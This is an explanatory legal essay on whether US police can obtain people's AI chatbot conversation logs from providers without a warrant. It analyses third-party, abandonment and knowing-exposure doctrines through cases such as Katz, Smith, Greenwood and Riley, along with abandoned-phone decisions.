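# Can police get AI chatbot prompts without a warrant? The Fourth Amendment, abandoned property and knowing exposure

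## The question and the legal terms it uses

Police in the United States generally need a warrant to search a person's private papers, but they may go through trash left at the curb without one, as the Supreme Court held in *California v. Greenwood* (1988). Chatbots have raised the question of which rule covers the conversations people have with them. The companies that run ChatGPT, Grok and similar services (the providers) store what users type and the chatbot's replies. Investigators have started asking for these conversation logs, which can be evidence of what someone knew or planned on a particular day.

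Suppose a restaurant owner asks a chatbot how fire investigators tell an accidental kitchen fire from a deliberate one. Three days later the restaurant burns down, and the next morning the owner deletes the chat. A detective then has a prosecutor send the chatbot's provider a subpoena, a demand for records that no judge has to approve beforehand. The prosecutor can argue that the chat is like discarded property, because the owner threw it away and the provider still had it when the police asked for it. The owner's lawyer will reply that the conversation was private and that the owner tried to destroy it.

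The example is invented, but similar cases exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) lists arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism among the offenses for which investigators have sought or used chatbot histories. In the Palisades Fire prosecution, the government alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Racovsky's *ChatGPT como testigo* (2026) cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 American civil and criminal cases in two years, which is still a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

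### Where a prompt goes and how police reach it

When the user presses enter, the device sends the prompt over the internet to the provider's servers, where the model produces a reply. The provider saves both in the account's history, so an old chat also appears on a new phone. To the user, the chat looks like a file on the device. Justice Elena Kagan described this feature of cloud storage in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location records from Google. She wrote that people often do not know whether their data is on the phone or on a remote server, and that it makes little difference to them.

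Providers keep prompts and outputs to improve quality and safety, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), so a safety reviewer can see a chat, or it can become training data for a later model. Mondaq's *Questions to AI Models May Be Discoverable* summarizes one chatbot's privacy policy, which covers both training and possible disclosure to government authorities. Deleting a chat removes it from the user's view, but how long the provider keeps its copy depends on the company's rules and sometimes on a court order.

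Police can get a user's chatbot prompts in four ways. They can search the user's phone or laptop, for which they generally need a warrant. They can ask the user for access. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which officers reported that the suspect gave them a passcode and consented to a search, and they found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. Police can also compel the provider to hand over its log of the chats, or the provider can hand it over without being asked.

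The question here concerns the provider's copy of a user's prompts, which police can get without ever dealing with the person whose thoughts it records. A search of the user's own laptop, by contrast, raises familiar problems, and a laptop on a desk has not been discarded like a bag of trash.

### What counts as a search, and what a warrant requires

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects." It also allows a warrant only on probable cause, under oath, with a particular description of the place to search and the things to seize. A seizure of property is a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. "Search" is harder to define, but the definition matters because the Amendment does not apply if the police have neither searched nor seized anything. In that case, they need no warrant and no good reason.

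To decide whether police had conducted a search, courts once looked mainly for a physical intrusion on private property. Such an intrusion still counts as a search, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967) added a broader test. FBI agents had attached a microphone and recorder to the outside of a public telephone booth and taped Katz placing bets. The appeals court found no violation because the agents had not entered the booth. The government also argued that Katz was visible through the booth's glass. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places." Katz had entered the booth to keep out "the uninvited ear", so it did not matter that people could see him.

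Justice John Harlan, who agreed with the result, wrote the test that later courts use. A government act is a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that the person actually had and that society is prepared to accept as reasonable.

A search for evidence of a crime normally requires a warrant, with exceptions, notably for emergencies and consent. Kagan restated the requirements for a warrant in *Chatrie*. A neutral magistrate, rather than the police, must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the place holds evidence of a crime. The warrant must also be particular, meaning that it limits the search tightly enough that officers cannot rummage.

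In *Katz*, the agents already had strong grounds for suspicion. They recorded only Katz's end of the calls, and their six recordings averaged about three minutes each. The Court accepted that a judge could have authorized exactly this surveillance. It reversed the conviction because the agents had not asked a judge and had set those limits themselves.

In the restaurant owner's case, the dispute is over whether a judge has to review the facts before the police can read the chat. The detective could probably get a warrant with sworn facts that tie the owner to the fire and a request limited to one account and a few weeks.

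### Exposure, abandonment and the third party

Someone who thinks the detective needs no warrant to read the chat must explain why reading it is not a search of anything the owner can still call private. They can make three different arguments, which people tend to treat as one.

The knowing-exposure argument starts from a sentence in *Katz*: "What a person knowingly exposes to the public" has no Fourth Amendment protection, even if the exposure happens at home. The rule requires that the person know they are exposing the thing and that the audience be the public. Harlan gave the example of exposing an object or a statement to the "plain view" of outsiders, which shows no intention of keeping it to oneself. A chat in a password-protected account does not fit this rule well, because the provider can read it but passers-by cannot.

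A person abandons property by giving up a claim to it, which courts judge from words and acts rather than private intentions. The former owner can then no longer object to a search of it. In the example, the only act that might count as abandonment is the deletion, and it is not a clear case. Deleting a chat might resemble putting a letter in the bin, but it might equally resemble burning the letter, which people do so that nobody else will read it. A user who never deletes anything has not abandoned anything, so the argument could apply to only some of the chats that police want.

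Under the third-party doctrine, a person keeps no reasonable expectation of privacy in information that they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank, and that the government then gets from that recipient. The doctrine applies even if the person didn't expose the information to the public or discard an object.

A password greatly weakens the argument that a user knowingly exposed a chat, and keeping the chat defeats the argument that the user abandoned it. Neither helps against the third-party doctrine, which, if it applies at all, applies as soon as the user sends a prompt. That doctrine is the most dangerous of the three for chatbot users, and it rests on two decisions from the 1970s.

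### Bank records and dialed numbers

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Miller* (1976) arose from an investigation into untaxed whiskey. In December 1972 a deputy sheriff in Georgia stopped a truck carrying distillery equipment. A few weeks later firefighters found a 7,500-gallon still and 175 gallons of whiskey at a burning warehouse rented by Mitch Miller. Treasury agents took Miller's two banks grand jury subpoenas that a court clerk had issued blank and the prosecutor's office had filled in. Without telling Miller, the banks let the agents inspect microfilm and gave them copies of checks, deposit slips and statements. At trial the prosecution used the checks to help prove purchases and a truck rental that furthered the conspiracy.

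Miller argued that the records were copies of personal papers, which the banks had received for a limited purpose. The Court disagreed, with two justices dissenting. It held that Miller neither owned nor possessed the records, which were the banks' business records of transactions in which the banks took part. It described checks as instruments of commerce, "not confidential communications," and said Miller had voluntarily conveyed the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. The Court reasoned that a depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass the information on, even if the depositor assumed that the bank would use it only for a limited purpose and keep it confidential. The Court also held that a federal law requiring banks to keep such records did not change the result.

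Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A robber in Baltimore had been making threatening calls to his victim, Patricia McDonough. Police traced a car to Michael Lee Smith. At their request, the telephone company installed a pen register, a device that records the numbers a customer dials, at its offices. The police had no warrant or court order. That same day, the device recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough.

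The Court found, by five votes to three, that there was no search. It doubted that people expect the numbers they dial to stay secret, since they know that the phone company needs those numbers to connect calls and can record them for billing. Even if Smith did expect secrecy, the Court found that expectation unreasonable because he had voluntarily given the numbers to the company. His lawyers argued that automatic switches, unlike human operators, do not remember local calls. The Court gave two replies that matter a good deal for chatbots. It said that the switch was merely the modern counterpart of the operator, and that it made no constitutional difference whether the company chose to keep a record, because it was free to keep one.

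Read this way, the two cases seem to weigh against the restaurant owner, even though only a machine read the prompt and the owner expected the provider to erase it.

But both rulings relied on the kind of information involved. In *Miller* the Court said it had to examine the nature of the particular documents, and it concluded that they were commercial paper. In *Smith* it stressed that a pen register does not record what anyone says. Lawyers distinguish content, which is what a communication says, from non-content, which is records about it such as names, times and internet addresses. A prompt is content. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting in *Smith*, pointed out that a caller's words also pass through the telephone company's equipment, which could record them, and that *Katz* still protects them. So words can't lose protection merely because they pass through a company's equipment.

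One reply to Stewart's point is that a telephone company carries words to somebody else, whereas a chatbot's provider operates the thing the user is addressing. In that respect the provider is more like Miller's bank, a party to the transaction, than like a telephone company. One of the main disagreements about prompts is how much this similarity matters.

Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected the doctrine's basic premise. Assuming a risk implies a choice, he wrote, and people have no realistic alternative to the telephone. He also argued that if known risks determine what is private, the government could shrink the Fourth Amendment's protection just by announcing that it will read samples of people's mail. He wanted courts to ask which risks a free society should force people to accept. The Court rejected his position in 1979, but much of it reappeared in the Court's later decisions on phone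 location.

None of this has produced a settled rule for chatbots. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, holds that the protection already exists, likening chat logs to letters and email, for which police must get a warrant. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's report on a panel at a 2026 privacy conference, more accurately treats the question as open, though the panelists wanted the same answer as EFF.

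### Why a statute is not enough

The detective may need a warrant anyway under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets out what legal process the government needs, from a subpoena up to a warrant, to make providers hand over stored communications. Congress passed it partly out of worry about the third-party doctrine. A Senate report warned that data under the control of a computer operator might have no constitutional protection.

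In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Act requires a warrant for both prompts and replies. She notes that for more than twenty years courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though there is only a computer at the other end, and have counted search queries and web form entries as contents. The argument is strong. The panelists in the Perkins Coie report broadly agreed, but conceded that the Act's technical and dated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

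Company policy adds some protection, but it is weaker because a company can change it. OpenAI says that it gives user content to law enforcement only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent. Pfefferkorn points out that the policy of xAI, which makes Grok, is looser because it mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants.

The Act probably requires a warrant, but it still matters whether the Constitution does too, because the remedies differ when police break the rule. If they violate the Fourth Amendment, the defendant can ask the judge to suppress the evidence (keep it out of the trial), though courts make an exception for officers who relied in good faith on a defective warrant. The Act has no suppression remedy. The U.S. Code's chapter *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* provides for a civil action, and under the U.S. Code's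 section *Exclusivity of remedies* (2021), the remedies in that chapter are the only ones for violations that are not also constitutional. A North Carolina appeals court applied this rule in *State v. Stitt* (2009). According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the defendant could not have the records suppressed even if the state had not fully complied with the Act.

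So if the subpoena for the restaurant owner's chat violated only the statute, the owner might be able to sue over it, but the jury could still read the chat.

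## California v. Greenwood: trash left at the curb

The rule that police may examine what a person has thrown away is older than the *Katz* test. It began with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hester v. United States* (1924). Revenue officers hiding fifty to a hundred yards from the house where Hester lived with his father saw him hand a quart bottle to a man named Henderson. Someone raised the alarm, Hester took a gallon jug from a car, and both men ran. One officer gave chase and fired a pistol. Hester dropped the jug, which broke but kept about a quart of its contents, and Henderson threw his bottle away. The officers also found a broken jar outside the house. All three containers held illegal whiskey.

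The officers had no warrant, and the Court assumed they were on the family's land. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the conviction anyway. He wrote that the men's own acts had disclosed the jug, the jar and the bottle, and that examining a container after its owner has abandoned it is not a seizure in the legal sense. He didn't say whether exposure or abandonment alone would have been enough.

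*Abel v. United States* (1960) is a clearer case of abandonment. Federal agents arrested Rudolf Abel, a Soviet spy, in his hotel room. While packing to leave, he put a hollowed-out pencil and a block of wood containing a cipher pad into the wastepaper basket. After he paid his bill and vacated the room, an FBI agent searched it with the hotel's permission. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Abel had thrown these things away, so they were *bona vacantia*, goods without an owner, and the government was free to take them. Four justices dissented, but they objected to the agents' use of an immigration warrant to arrest Abel and search his belongings, not to the search of the basket.

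Nobody passing on the street could have looked into that basket. Abel lost because he had abandoned the objects and because the hotel, which by then controlled the room, let the agent in. In *United States v. Minker* (1961), a federal court applied the same reasoning to a trash barrel that a contractor had lawfully emptied.

### The bags on Greenwood's curb

In early 1984 Jenny Stracner, an investigator with the Laguna Beach police in California, learned of a tip that a truck full of drugs was on its way to Billy Greenwood's address. A neighbor had also complained about cars stopping at the house for a few minutes late at night. Stracner watched the house and saw similar visits. On April 6 she asked the regular trash collector to pick up Greenwood's bags and give them to her without mixing in anyone else's garbage. The collector cleaned out the truck's bin, picked up the bags from the curb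 and gave them to her.

Stracner found signs of drug use in the bags and described them in a sworn application for a warrant to search the house. Officers found cocaine and hashish there and arrested Greenwood and a second person. After the two posted bail, the late-night visits continued. In May another investigator got Greenwood's trash from the collector in the same way, obtained a second warrant and found more drugs. Both times, the police used the trash to get the probable cause they lacked for searching the house, and a detective could use a chat log in the same way.

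The California trial court dismissed the charges under *People v. Krivda* (1971), in which the California Supreme Court had held that warrantless trash searches violated both the federal and state constitutions. The trial court found that the police had no probable cause without the trash. The state appeals court agreed, and the California Supreme Court declined to review the case. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–2, with Justice Anthony Kennedy taking no part.

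Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, applied the *Katz* test. He accepted that Greenwood may not have expected anyone to look inside the bags, which were opaque and would soon have been mixed with other people's garbage at the dump. But he concluded that society would not accept this expectation of privacy as reasonable. He wrote that everyone knows bags at the curb are "readily accessible to animals, children, scavengers, snoops," and other members of the public. His footnotes cite a dog that dragged a garbage bag into a neighbor's yard and a tabloid reporter who took five bags from the sidewalk outside Henry Kissinger's home.

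White also pointed out that Greenwood had put the bags out to give them to a stranger, the trash collector, who might have sorted through them or let others do so, including the police. White then quoted the sentence in *Katz* about what a person knowingly exposes to the public and cited *Smith*, the case on dialed telephone numbers.

White's argument about the trash collector could hurt chatbot users. Animals can't get into a chat log as they can a trash bag, but the provider can read the log and let the police read it too. White relied on the collector's ability to look in people's bags, without asking whether Greenwood's collector ever did.

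### Exposure or abandonment

White's opinion in *Greenwood* never uses the word "abandoned," though people often summarize the case as a ruling that trash is abandoned property. He referred to items that Greenwood had "discarded," but he discussed who could get at the bags. In an earlier trash case, *California v. Rooney* (1987), he had written in dissent that a person's property interest in trash does not settle the Fourth Amendment question. Justice William Brennan quoted that line in his *Greenwood* dissent and read the Court's opinion as rejecting the state's abandonment theory. He added that seven of the eleven federal appeals decisions White had cited for support rested entirely or almost entirely on that theory.

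Lower courts have differed on whether *Greenwood* rests on public exposure or abandonment. In *United States v. Hedrick* (1991), a federal appeals court explained the decision by the extent to which the garbage was exposed to the public. In *United States v. Scott* (1992), the First Circuit cited White's reference to discarding in rejecting the defendant's argument that the Supreme Court had declined to rely on abandonment. *Chapter 59*, in a legal manual from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, also lists garbage at the curb as abandoned property.

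The reading in *Hedrick* is closer to what White wrote. If abandonment had been enough, he could have cited *Abel*, which he didn't, and he would have had no need to mention snoops and scavengers. The choice of reading matters particularly for deleted chats. If *Greenwood* is about exposure, its reasoning doesn't cover a chat deleted from a password-protected account, because deleting the chat shows it to nobody. If *Greenwood* is about abandonment, deletion might end Fourth Amendment protection no matter where the provider keeps its copy, just as dropping the cipher pad in the wastebasket of a private hotel room did in *Abel*.

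### Brennan's dissent

Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, relied on the Court's earlier decisions about closed containers. The Court had protected the contents of a double-locked footlocker, an unlocked suitcase and packages wrapped in green plastic, and it had refused to make protection depend on how respectable a container looked. If Greenwood had been carrying his belongings down the street in identical bags, the police would have needed a warrant to open them. Brennan saw no reason for a different rule when Greenwood was throwing the contents out. A bag of trash, he wrote, can reveal a person's health, reading, finances, politics and love life.

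Brennan then answered the majority's argument about snoops. Greenwood, he argued, had exposed only the outside of some opaque bags to the public. A meddler might open one, but that possibility does not make the contents less private, just as the risk of burglary or of an operator listening in does not make homes or telephone calls less private. Brennan would have let the police look if a scavenger had actually torn a bag open and spilled its contents, but he objected to treating that risk as though it had already happened.

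Justice Brennan, dissenting, gave two answers to the argument that Greenwood had handed his trash to a collector who could look through it. First, Greenwood had little choice, because county ordinances required residents to have their garbage removed at least weekly and made it illegal to burn it. Second, people hand letters and parcels to carriers who could open them, yet the Court had held since 1878 that police need a warrant to open sealed mail.

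White replied to Brennan in two footnotes. In one he denied that the ruling rested on the Kissinger episode alone. In the other he wrote that the Court was "distinctly unimpressed" with Brennan's prediction that the decision would shock society, given how few judges shared the dissenters' view. Neither footnote answers the comparison with the mail. White could have answered that someone who posts a letter wants the carrier to deliver it intact, whereas someone who puts out trash only wants it to go away. That distinction is fair, but it does not help the police with chatbots, because a user sends a prompt to get a reply and usually expects to find the conversation still there the next day.

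### Gorsuch and the raccoons

Thirty years after *Greenwood*, Justice Neil Gorsuch criticized the decision and rejected the *Katz* test itself. He was dissenting in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where the Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a phone company's records of where a customer's phone has been. He used *Greenwood* as an example of how badly judges guess at what society considers private. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Fourth Amendment*, he wrote that "the habits of raccoons don't prove much about the habits of the country." He also doubted that most people who caught a neighbor rummaging through their garbage would think it unreasonable to confront him.

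Defenders of *Greenwood* can reply that the ease with which animals and strangers get into curbside trash is only half of White's opinion, and that his argument about handing the bags to a collector would survive without it. They can also say that anger at a neighbor who rummages through the trash may show only that rummaging is rude. Finally, White cited court rulings as evidence of what society accepts. Every federal appeals court to rule on the question, and the vast majority of state courts, had allowed such searches. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because judges are a small and unusual sample of the country, and many of them had relied on abandonment instead of asking what people expect.

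A better defense of *Greenwood* keeps White's result but drops his reasoning. Gorsuch preferred what he called the traditional approach to the Fourth Amendment, which asks, roughly, whether the thing searched belonged to the person under the law. *Property, Privacy, and Justice Gorsuch's Expansive Fourth Amendment Originalism* (Kahn-Fogel, 2020) analyzes this approach at length. Greenwood might well have lost under it too, because a person can hardly claim a bag of garbage he no longer owns as one of his "effects." But this defense would do little for a detective who wants a chat that the user has kept, since the user has not given it up.

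*Greenwood* remains the law. A dissent in *Chatrie*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in June 2026, cited *Greenwood* as a limit on what *Katz* protects.

### Shredded paper and drinking straws

Courts have since applied the trash rule to people who tried harder than Greenwood to keep their secrets. On June 28, 1989, tax agents took garbage from the curb outside Alan Scott's home in West Roxbury, Boston. Much of it was shredded. The agents "painstakingly reconstructed" it and used it to get a warrant for the house, according to the Massachusetts federal district court's opinion in *United States v. Scott* (1991). The trial judge suppressed the evidence, and the government appealed.

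The First Circuit sided with the government. It accepted that shredding the papers showed a desire, or at least a hope, that nobody could read them. But Scott had still put the strips out where others could take them, and his hope did not give him a right to privacy in them. The court compared him to someone who throws away papers written in a secret code and is surprised when the police break it.

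*Scott* is the most dangerous of the trash cases for a user who deletes a chat, because a prosecutor can call deletion a form of electronic shredding. But Scott left his shredded documents on a public street. A deleted chat that survives on the provider's servers is more like shredded paper in a locked room at a storage company, and *Scott* does not hold that agents may enter such a room and piece the strips together.

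A different dispute, over DNA on discarded objects, is whether people who give up an object also give up everything it can reveal. The Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa v. Charles Aaron Amble and John Joseph Mandracchia* (2025), itself a trash case, restates the court's earlier ruling in *State v. Burns* (2023). Burns left a used drinking straw at a restaurant, and the police took his DNA from it. The court held that he had abandoned the straw, so it was no longer his "effect." The Alameda County District Attorney's Office takes the same view of a discarded cigarette.

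Critics reply that people cannot choose whether to shed cells, as they can choose whether to leave a straw on the table. Maryland's highest court divided four to three on this point in *Raynor v. State* (2014). A rape suspect had refused to give a DNA sample, so the police swabbed the armrests of the chair he had used at the station. The majority allowed the DNA test because it served only to identify him, much as a fingerprint would. The dissent argued that people would have to wear hazmat suits to keep their DNA private.

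Neither side's argument fully applies to prompts. Users choose the words they type, so they can't argue, as Raynor could, that they gave the information away without meaning to. But a detective who reads a chat learns far more than who wrote it, so the majority's reason for allowing the test doesn't apply.

### State courts that refused to follow

White acknowledged in *Greenwood* that states may protect their residents more strongly under their own constitutions. California and Hawaii had already done so for trash. But since 1982 California's constitution has barred courts from suppressing evidence only because a search violated state law, so prosecutors there could still use what the police found.

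In *State v. Hempele* (1990), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that, under the state constitution, police may take a garbage bag from the curb without any particular reason but need a warrant based on probable cause to search it. The same distinction would suit digital records well. A judge could let investigators have a provider preserve a chat and still require a warrant before anyone reads it.

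Iowa followed in 2021 and then changed course. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* reports that an officer in Clear Lake searched Nicholas Wright's trash in an alley three times without a warrant. According to the Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa v. Nicholas Dean Wright*, police used evidence from the bags to get a warrant for his home, where they found two grams of marijuana and several capsules of a prescription drug. The Institute for Justice's *State Con Law Case of the Week* reports that the court ruled for Wright by four votes to three. The court relied only on the Iowa Constitution.

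Much of the *Wright* ruling depended on a local ordinance that allowed only licensed collectors to take garbage set out for collection. Because of the ordinance, the majority held that Wright had not yet abandoned his trash when the officer took it, that the officer had committed a trespass, and that Wright could reasonably expect nobody but the collector to touch the bags.

In its next session, the Iowa legislature passed a law to counter the decision. The legislature declared that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in garbage set out in a publicly accessible place, that local ordinances cannot create one, that such garbage is abandoned property and not constitutionally protected papers or effects, and that officers may search it without a warrant.

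A Des Moines case soon tested the statute. On three Mondays in July 2023, at about five in the morning, a detective took garbage bags from the curb outside a house. He found marijuana packaging and other signs of dealing and used them to get a warrant for the house. A trial judge struck down the whole statute, reasoning that the legislature had tried to decide a constitutional question that belongs to the courts. In 2025 the Iowa Supreme Court reversed. It upheld only the provision that makes such garbage abandoned property, and declined to rule on the rest or to overrule *Wright*. The majority reasoned that *Wright* had relied on property law, which the legislature may change.

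Justice McDermott dissented. He argued that if lawmakers can remove a constitutional right by redefining a word, they could declare that land needed for a road is not private property and then pay its owner nothing. He also thought that residents don't really choose to abandon their trash, since Des Moines charges most households for collection whether they use it or not, and they aren't allowed to burn it. Finally, he argued that the majority had ignored *Wright*'s separate reasoning about what people expect, which was that someone who knows they will lose privacy in one way, to a garbage collector, can still object to losing it in another, to a police officer.

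That last point is the most useful part of the Iowa cases for chatbot users, because people who know that a safety reviewer might read their chats have not necessarily accepted that a detective will. But Wright's rights depended partly on an ordinance, and they shrank when the legislature overrode it. A user whose constitutional claim rests on the Stored Communications Act or a provider's terms of service could likewise lose it if Congress amended the Act or the provider changed its terms.

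### What the trash rule depends on

These decisions suggest four conditions that make warrantless trash searches easy to justify: the owner has given up control of the trash, strangers can get at it, nobody has agreed to keep it private, and the owner intends it to be destroyed. White explicitly relied only on the access that strangers and the collector had. The other conditions come from the abandonment cases or from how garbage collection ordinarily works.

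A saved chat differs most plainly from trash because the user hasn't given up control of it. Greenwood had no plan to get his bags back, while a chatbot user can reopen an old conversation, add to it or delete it. In *Chatrie*, Gorsuch treated similar powers over location records as signs of ownership. According to Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy*, he also wrote that things entrusted to a third party for agreed purposes remain the owner's. A deleted chat is a harder case because the user can no longer open it. Still, users who press delete are telling the provider what to do with the chat, and people don't usually give instructions about things they no longer care about.

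A password keeps the strangers White listed, such as snoops, out of a chatbot account, so a prosecutor would have to rely on comparing the provider's staff to the trash collector.

Whether anyone has agreed to keep the thing private is much harder to settle. White mentioned no promise by the collector to leave the bags closed. According to the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, people lose their privacy in things they give to someone with no legal obligation to keep them private, but may keep it in things they leave with someone for safekeeping. A chatbot provider falls somewhere between these cases because it promises some confidentiality but reserves the right to review chats and answer legal demands. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether the promise or the reserved rights matter more.

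An intent to destroy something can count for or against its owner. Greenwood and Scott both argued that they had meant nobody to read what they threw out, and both lost, while the Court in *Abel* treated throwing something away as proof that the owner had no further claim to it. A user who keeps a chat does not intend to destroy it, so the condition of intended destruction is not met. The restaurant owner who deleted a chat did intend that, but *Scott* suggests that this intent alone would not protect it. Scott's strips, however, were lying in the street when the agents collected them. The owner's chat was still in an account that only the owner and the provider could open, and if it survived deletion, it did so because the provider had not yet erased it or a court had ordered the provider to keep it.

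## Abandoned phones and computers after Riley v. California

A phone can reveal years of a household's life, compared with a few days for a bag of trash. People leave phones behind in stolen cars, at crime scenes and in houses they have sold. When police find one, a prosecutor can cite *Abel* and the curbside trash rule to argue that the owner gave up the contents along with the phone. Courts have split on that argument, and their reasons offer some guidance on what might happen when someone stops using a chatbot account.

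### Why police need a warrant to read a phone they already hold

In *Riley v. California* (2014), a U.S. Supreme Court case, police took a phone from a man they were arresting and looked through it without a warrant. Prosecutors used some of the photographs at his trial. Everyone accepted that the police could take the phone, but the parties disputed whether they needed a warrant to search it.

Officers who arrest someone may normally search that person and whatever they are carrying without a warrant. In 1973 the Court applied this exception to a crumpled cigarette pack that an officer had opened. The exception is meant to protect officers and to stop suspects from destroying evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court in *Riley*, found that neither reason applied to data. Data on a phone can't physically harm an officer, and once the police hold the phone, they can generally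 keep its contents safe while they ask a judge for a warrant.

Roberts also thought that reading a phone intrudes far more than emptying a pocket. A phone holds messages, photographs, bank records and web searches, often going back years, and searching it would typically reveal more than "the most exhaustive search of a house." So taking a device and reading it are separate acts, and police generally need a warrant to read it. But Roberts said other exceptions to the warrant requirement might justify searching a particular phone. He gave emergencies as an example and did not discuss abandonment.

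### Phones left behind by people running from the police

The Washington Supreme Court took up that question in *State v. Samalia* (2016). An officer in Yakima followed a stolen car until the driver got out and ran. The officer lost him, returned to the car and found a cell phone near the center console. He called people in its contact list and told one of them, Deylene Telles, that he wanted to return the phone. When she came to meet him, a sergeant arrested her and used the found phone to call hers, which displayed Adrian Samalia's name and picture.

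The court ruled for the state under Washington's own constitution. It agreed that a phone's contents are private, but it read *Riley* as a decision about the purposes of arrest searches, which it considered unrelated to abandonment. It reasoned that a person who leaves something behind to escape the police exposes it, and all the information in it, to anyone who finds it. The court treated lost property differently. In an earlier Washington case, a woman had left her purse in a shoe department and rushed back to look for it, so the police needed a warrant to open it.

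In *United States v. Small* (2019), the Fourth Circuit reached the same result under the Fourth Amendment. Dontae Small was fleeing in a stolen car when he drove through a fence around the National Security Agency's grounds in Maryland, crashed and disappeared. About 200 officers searched for him overnight. They found a bloody shirt and a hat, and about three hours later they found a phone in the grass some fifty yards away. It was receiving calls from "Sincere my Wife," and an agent who called the number back learned that the phone was Small's.

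The court warned that judges should not casually infer abandonment, since people lose phones all the time. But it found that Small had abandoned his, because his shirt had not come off by accident and a fugitive has a reason to throw away a phone that police can track. Small also argued that even if he had abandoned the phone, he had not abandoned the data on it. The court rejected this in a footnote, saying only that *Riley* had left room for other exceptions to the warrant requirement and that abandonment was one.

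The footnote is too short to settle the matter. Someone who throws away a phone because the police can track it is trying to keep them from learning something, so it is odd to conclude that he no longer cares who reads his messages. The courts' reasoning would also allow much deeper searches than the ones they reviewed, in which officers did fairly little with the phones. In *Samalia* they used the contact list. In *Small* they made and answered calls and removed the battery to find the serial number, then got warrants for the texts and browsing history.

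Justice Yu, dissenting in *Samalia*, pointed out that in older cases involving objects like Hester's jug of whiskey, taking the object was most of the intrusion, whereas reading a phone is far more intrusive than taking it. She quoted a civil liberties group's argument that nobody thinks abandoning a key lets the police enter the house it opens. She also worried about victims. The officer had testified that he couldn't recall whether he thought the phone might belong to the car's rightful owner, and a later ruling in the owner's favor could not have undone the search.

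Police can often identify a phone's owner without reading its data. In *Martinez v. State of Texas* (Texas Court of Appeals, 2024), officers opened a phone abandoned at a crime scene solely to find its identifying number, then used that number to apply for a warrant for the data.

### Passcodes and hidden drives

*State of Florida v. K.C.* (2016), decided by the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal, began much like *Samalia*, with two people running from a stolen car and leaving a phone inside. This phone had a passcode. Several months later, a forensic detective unlocked it without a warrant and found that it belonged to K.C., a minor. The court held that the police needed a warrant because a passcode clearly shows an intention to protect everything on the phone "or able to be accessed by it," and its purpose is to keep strangers out when the owner doesn't have the phone. There was also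 no emergency, since the police had held the phone for months.

The reasoning in *K.C.* is a good answer to the Washington court's point about exposure, because a stranger who finds a locked phone ordinarily cannot read it. In June 2017, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Florida v. K. C.*, but that does not mean the Court endorsed the ruling.

South Carolina's courts, by contrast, held in *State v. Brown* that a burglar had abandoned the locked phone he left in a victim's home. *The Abandonment of Digital Devices*, a survey by University of North Carolina law professor Welty, quotes the state supreme court's reasoning that people who lose something valuable normally look for it. The court saw no evidence that Brown had called the phone, contacted his service provider or gone back for it in the days before the search.

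Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Fisher* (2022), a burglar can abandon his phone even if he stays away only because he fears arrest. In that case, two brothers had hidden a phone and two drives in attic insulation. After their arrest, they asked a third brother to fetch the devices, but he could not find them, and one of the two sold the house from custody. More than nine months passed before the new owner let a detective search the attic. The court found that the brothers had abandoned the devices, even if they gave up only to avoid detection.

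*Fisher* offers less guidance on data than it seems to. An FBI agent had obtained a warrant before searching the devices. Nobody had asked the court to consider the data separately from the devices, and the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) points out that neither the defendants nor the judges cited *Riley*.

### Giving up the phone and giving up the data

The Ninth Circuit considered that question in *United States v. Hunt* (2025). In December 2017 a gunman shot Dontae Hunt five times, and Hunt dropped his iPhone. His girlfriend picked up his satchel and took him to a hospital, but the phone stayed behind. Police in Eugene, Oregon, collected it and held it for more than two years, until federal drug investigators got a warrant to search it. The trial judge ruled that Hunt had abandoned the phone and could not challenge the search.

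The Ninth Circuit rejected the rule sought by the ACLU and its allies, that abandonment never applies to a phone's data. But it told judges to consider separately whether a person meant to give up the device and whether they meant to give up the data. Like Yu, it compared a phone to a house key. It then found that Hunt had abandoned neither the device nor the data, since he had five bullet wounds and was looking for help. The government argued that he had never asked the police for the phone. The court called this an important fact, but noted that officers had given him a receipt for a white iPhone they took at the hospital and none for the black one in dispute, so he had little reason to think they had it. Hunt still lost, because the agents had a warrant and had not kept the phone unreasonably long.

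Halbeck, writing for EFF, predicts that courts will now rarely find that someone meant to give up the privacy of phone data. That seems likely for lost phones in the western states the court covers. But because Hunt had not abandoned his phone, the court did not have to decide how to treat the data on a phone that its owner threw away. The court also accepted *Fisher* as an example of people giving up both a device and its data.

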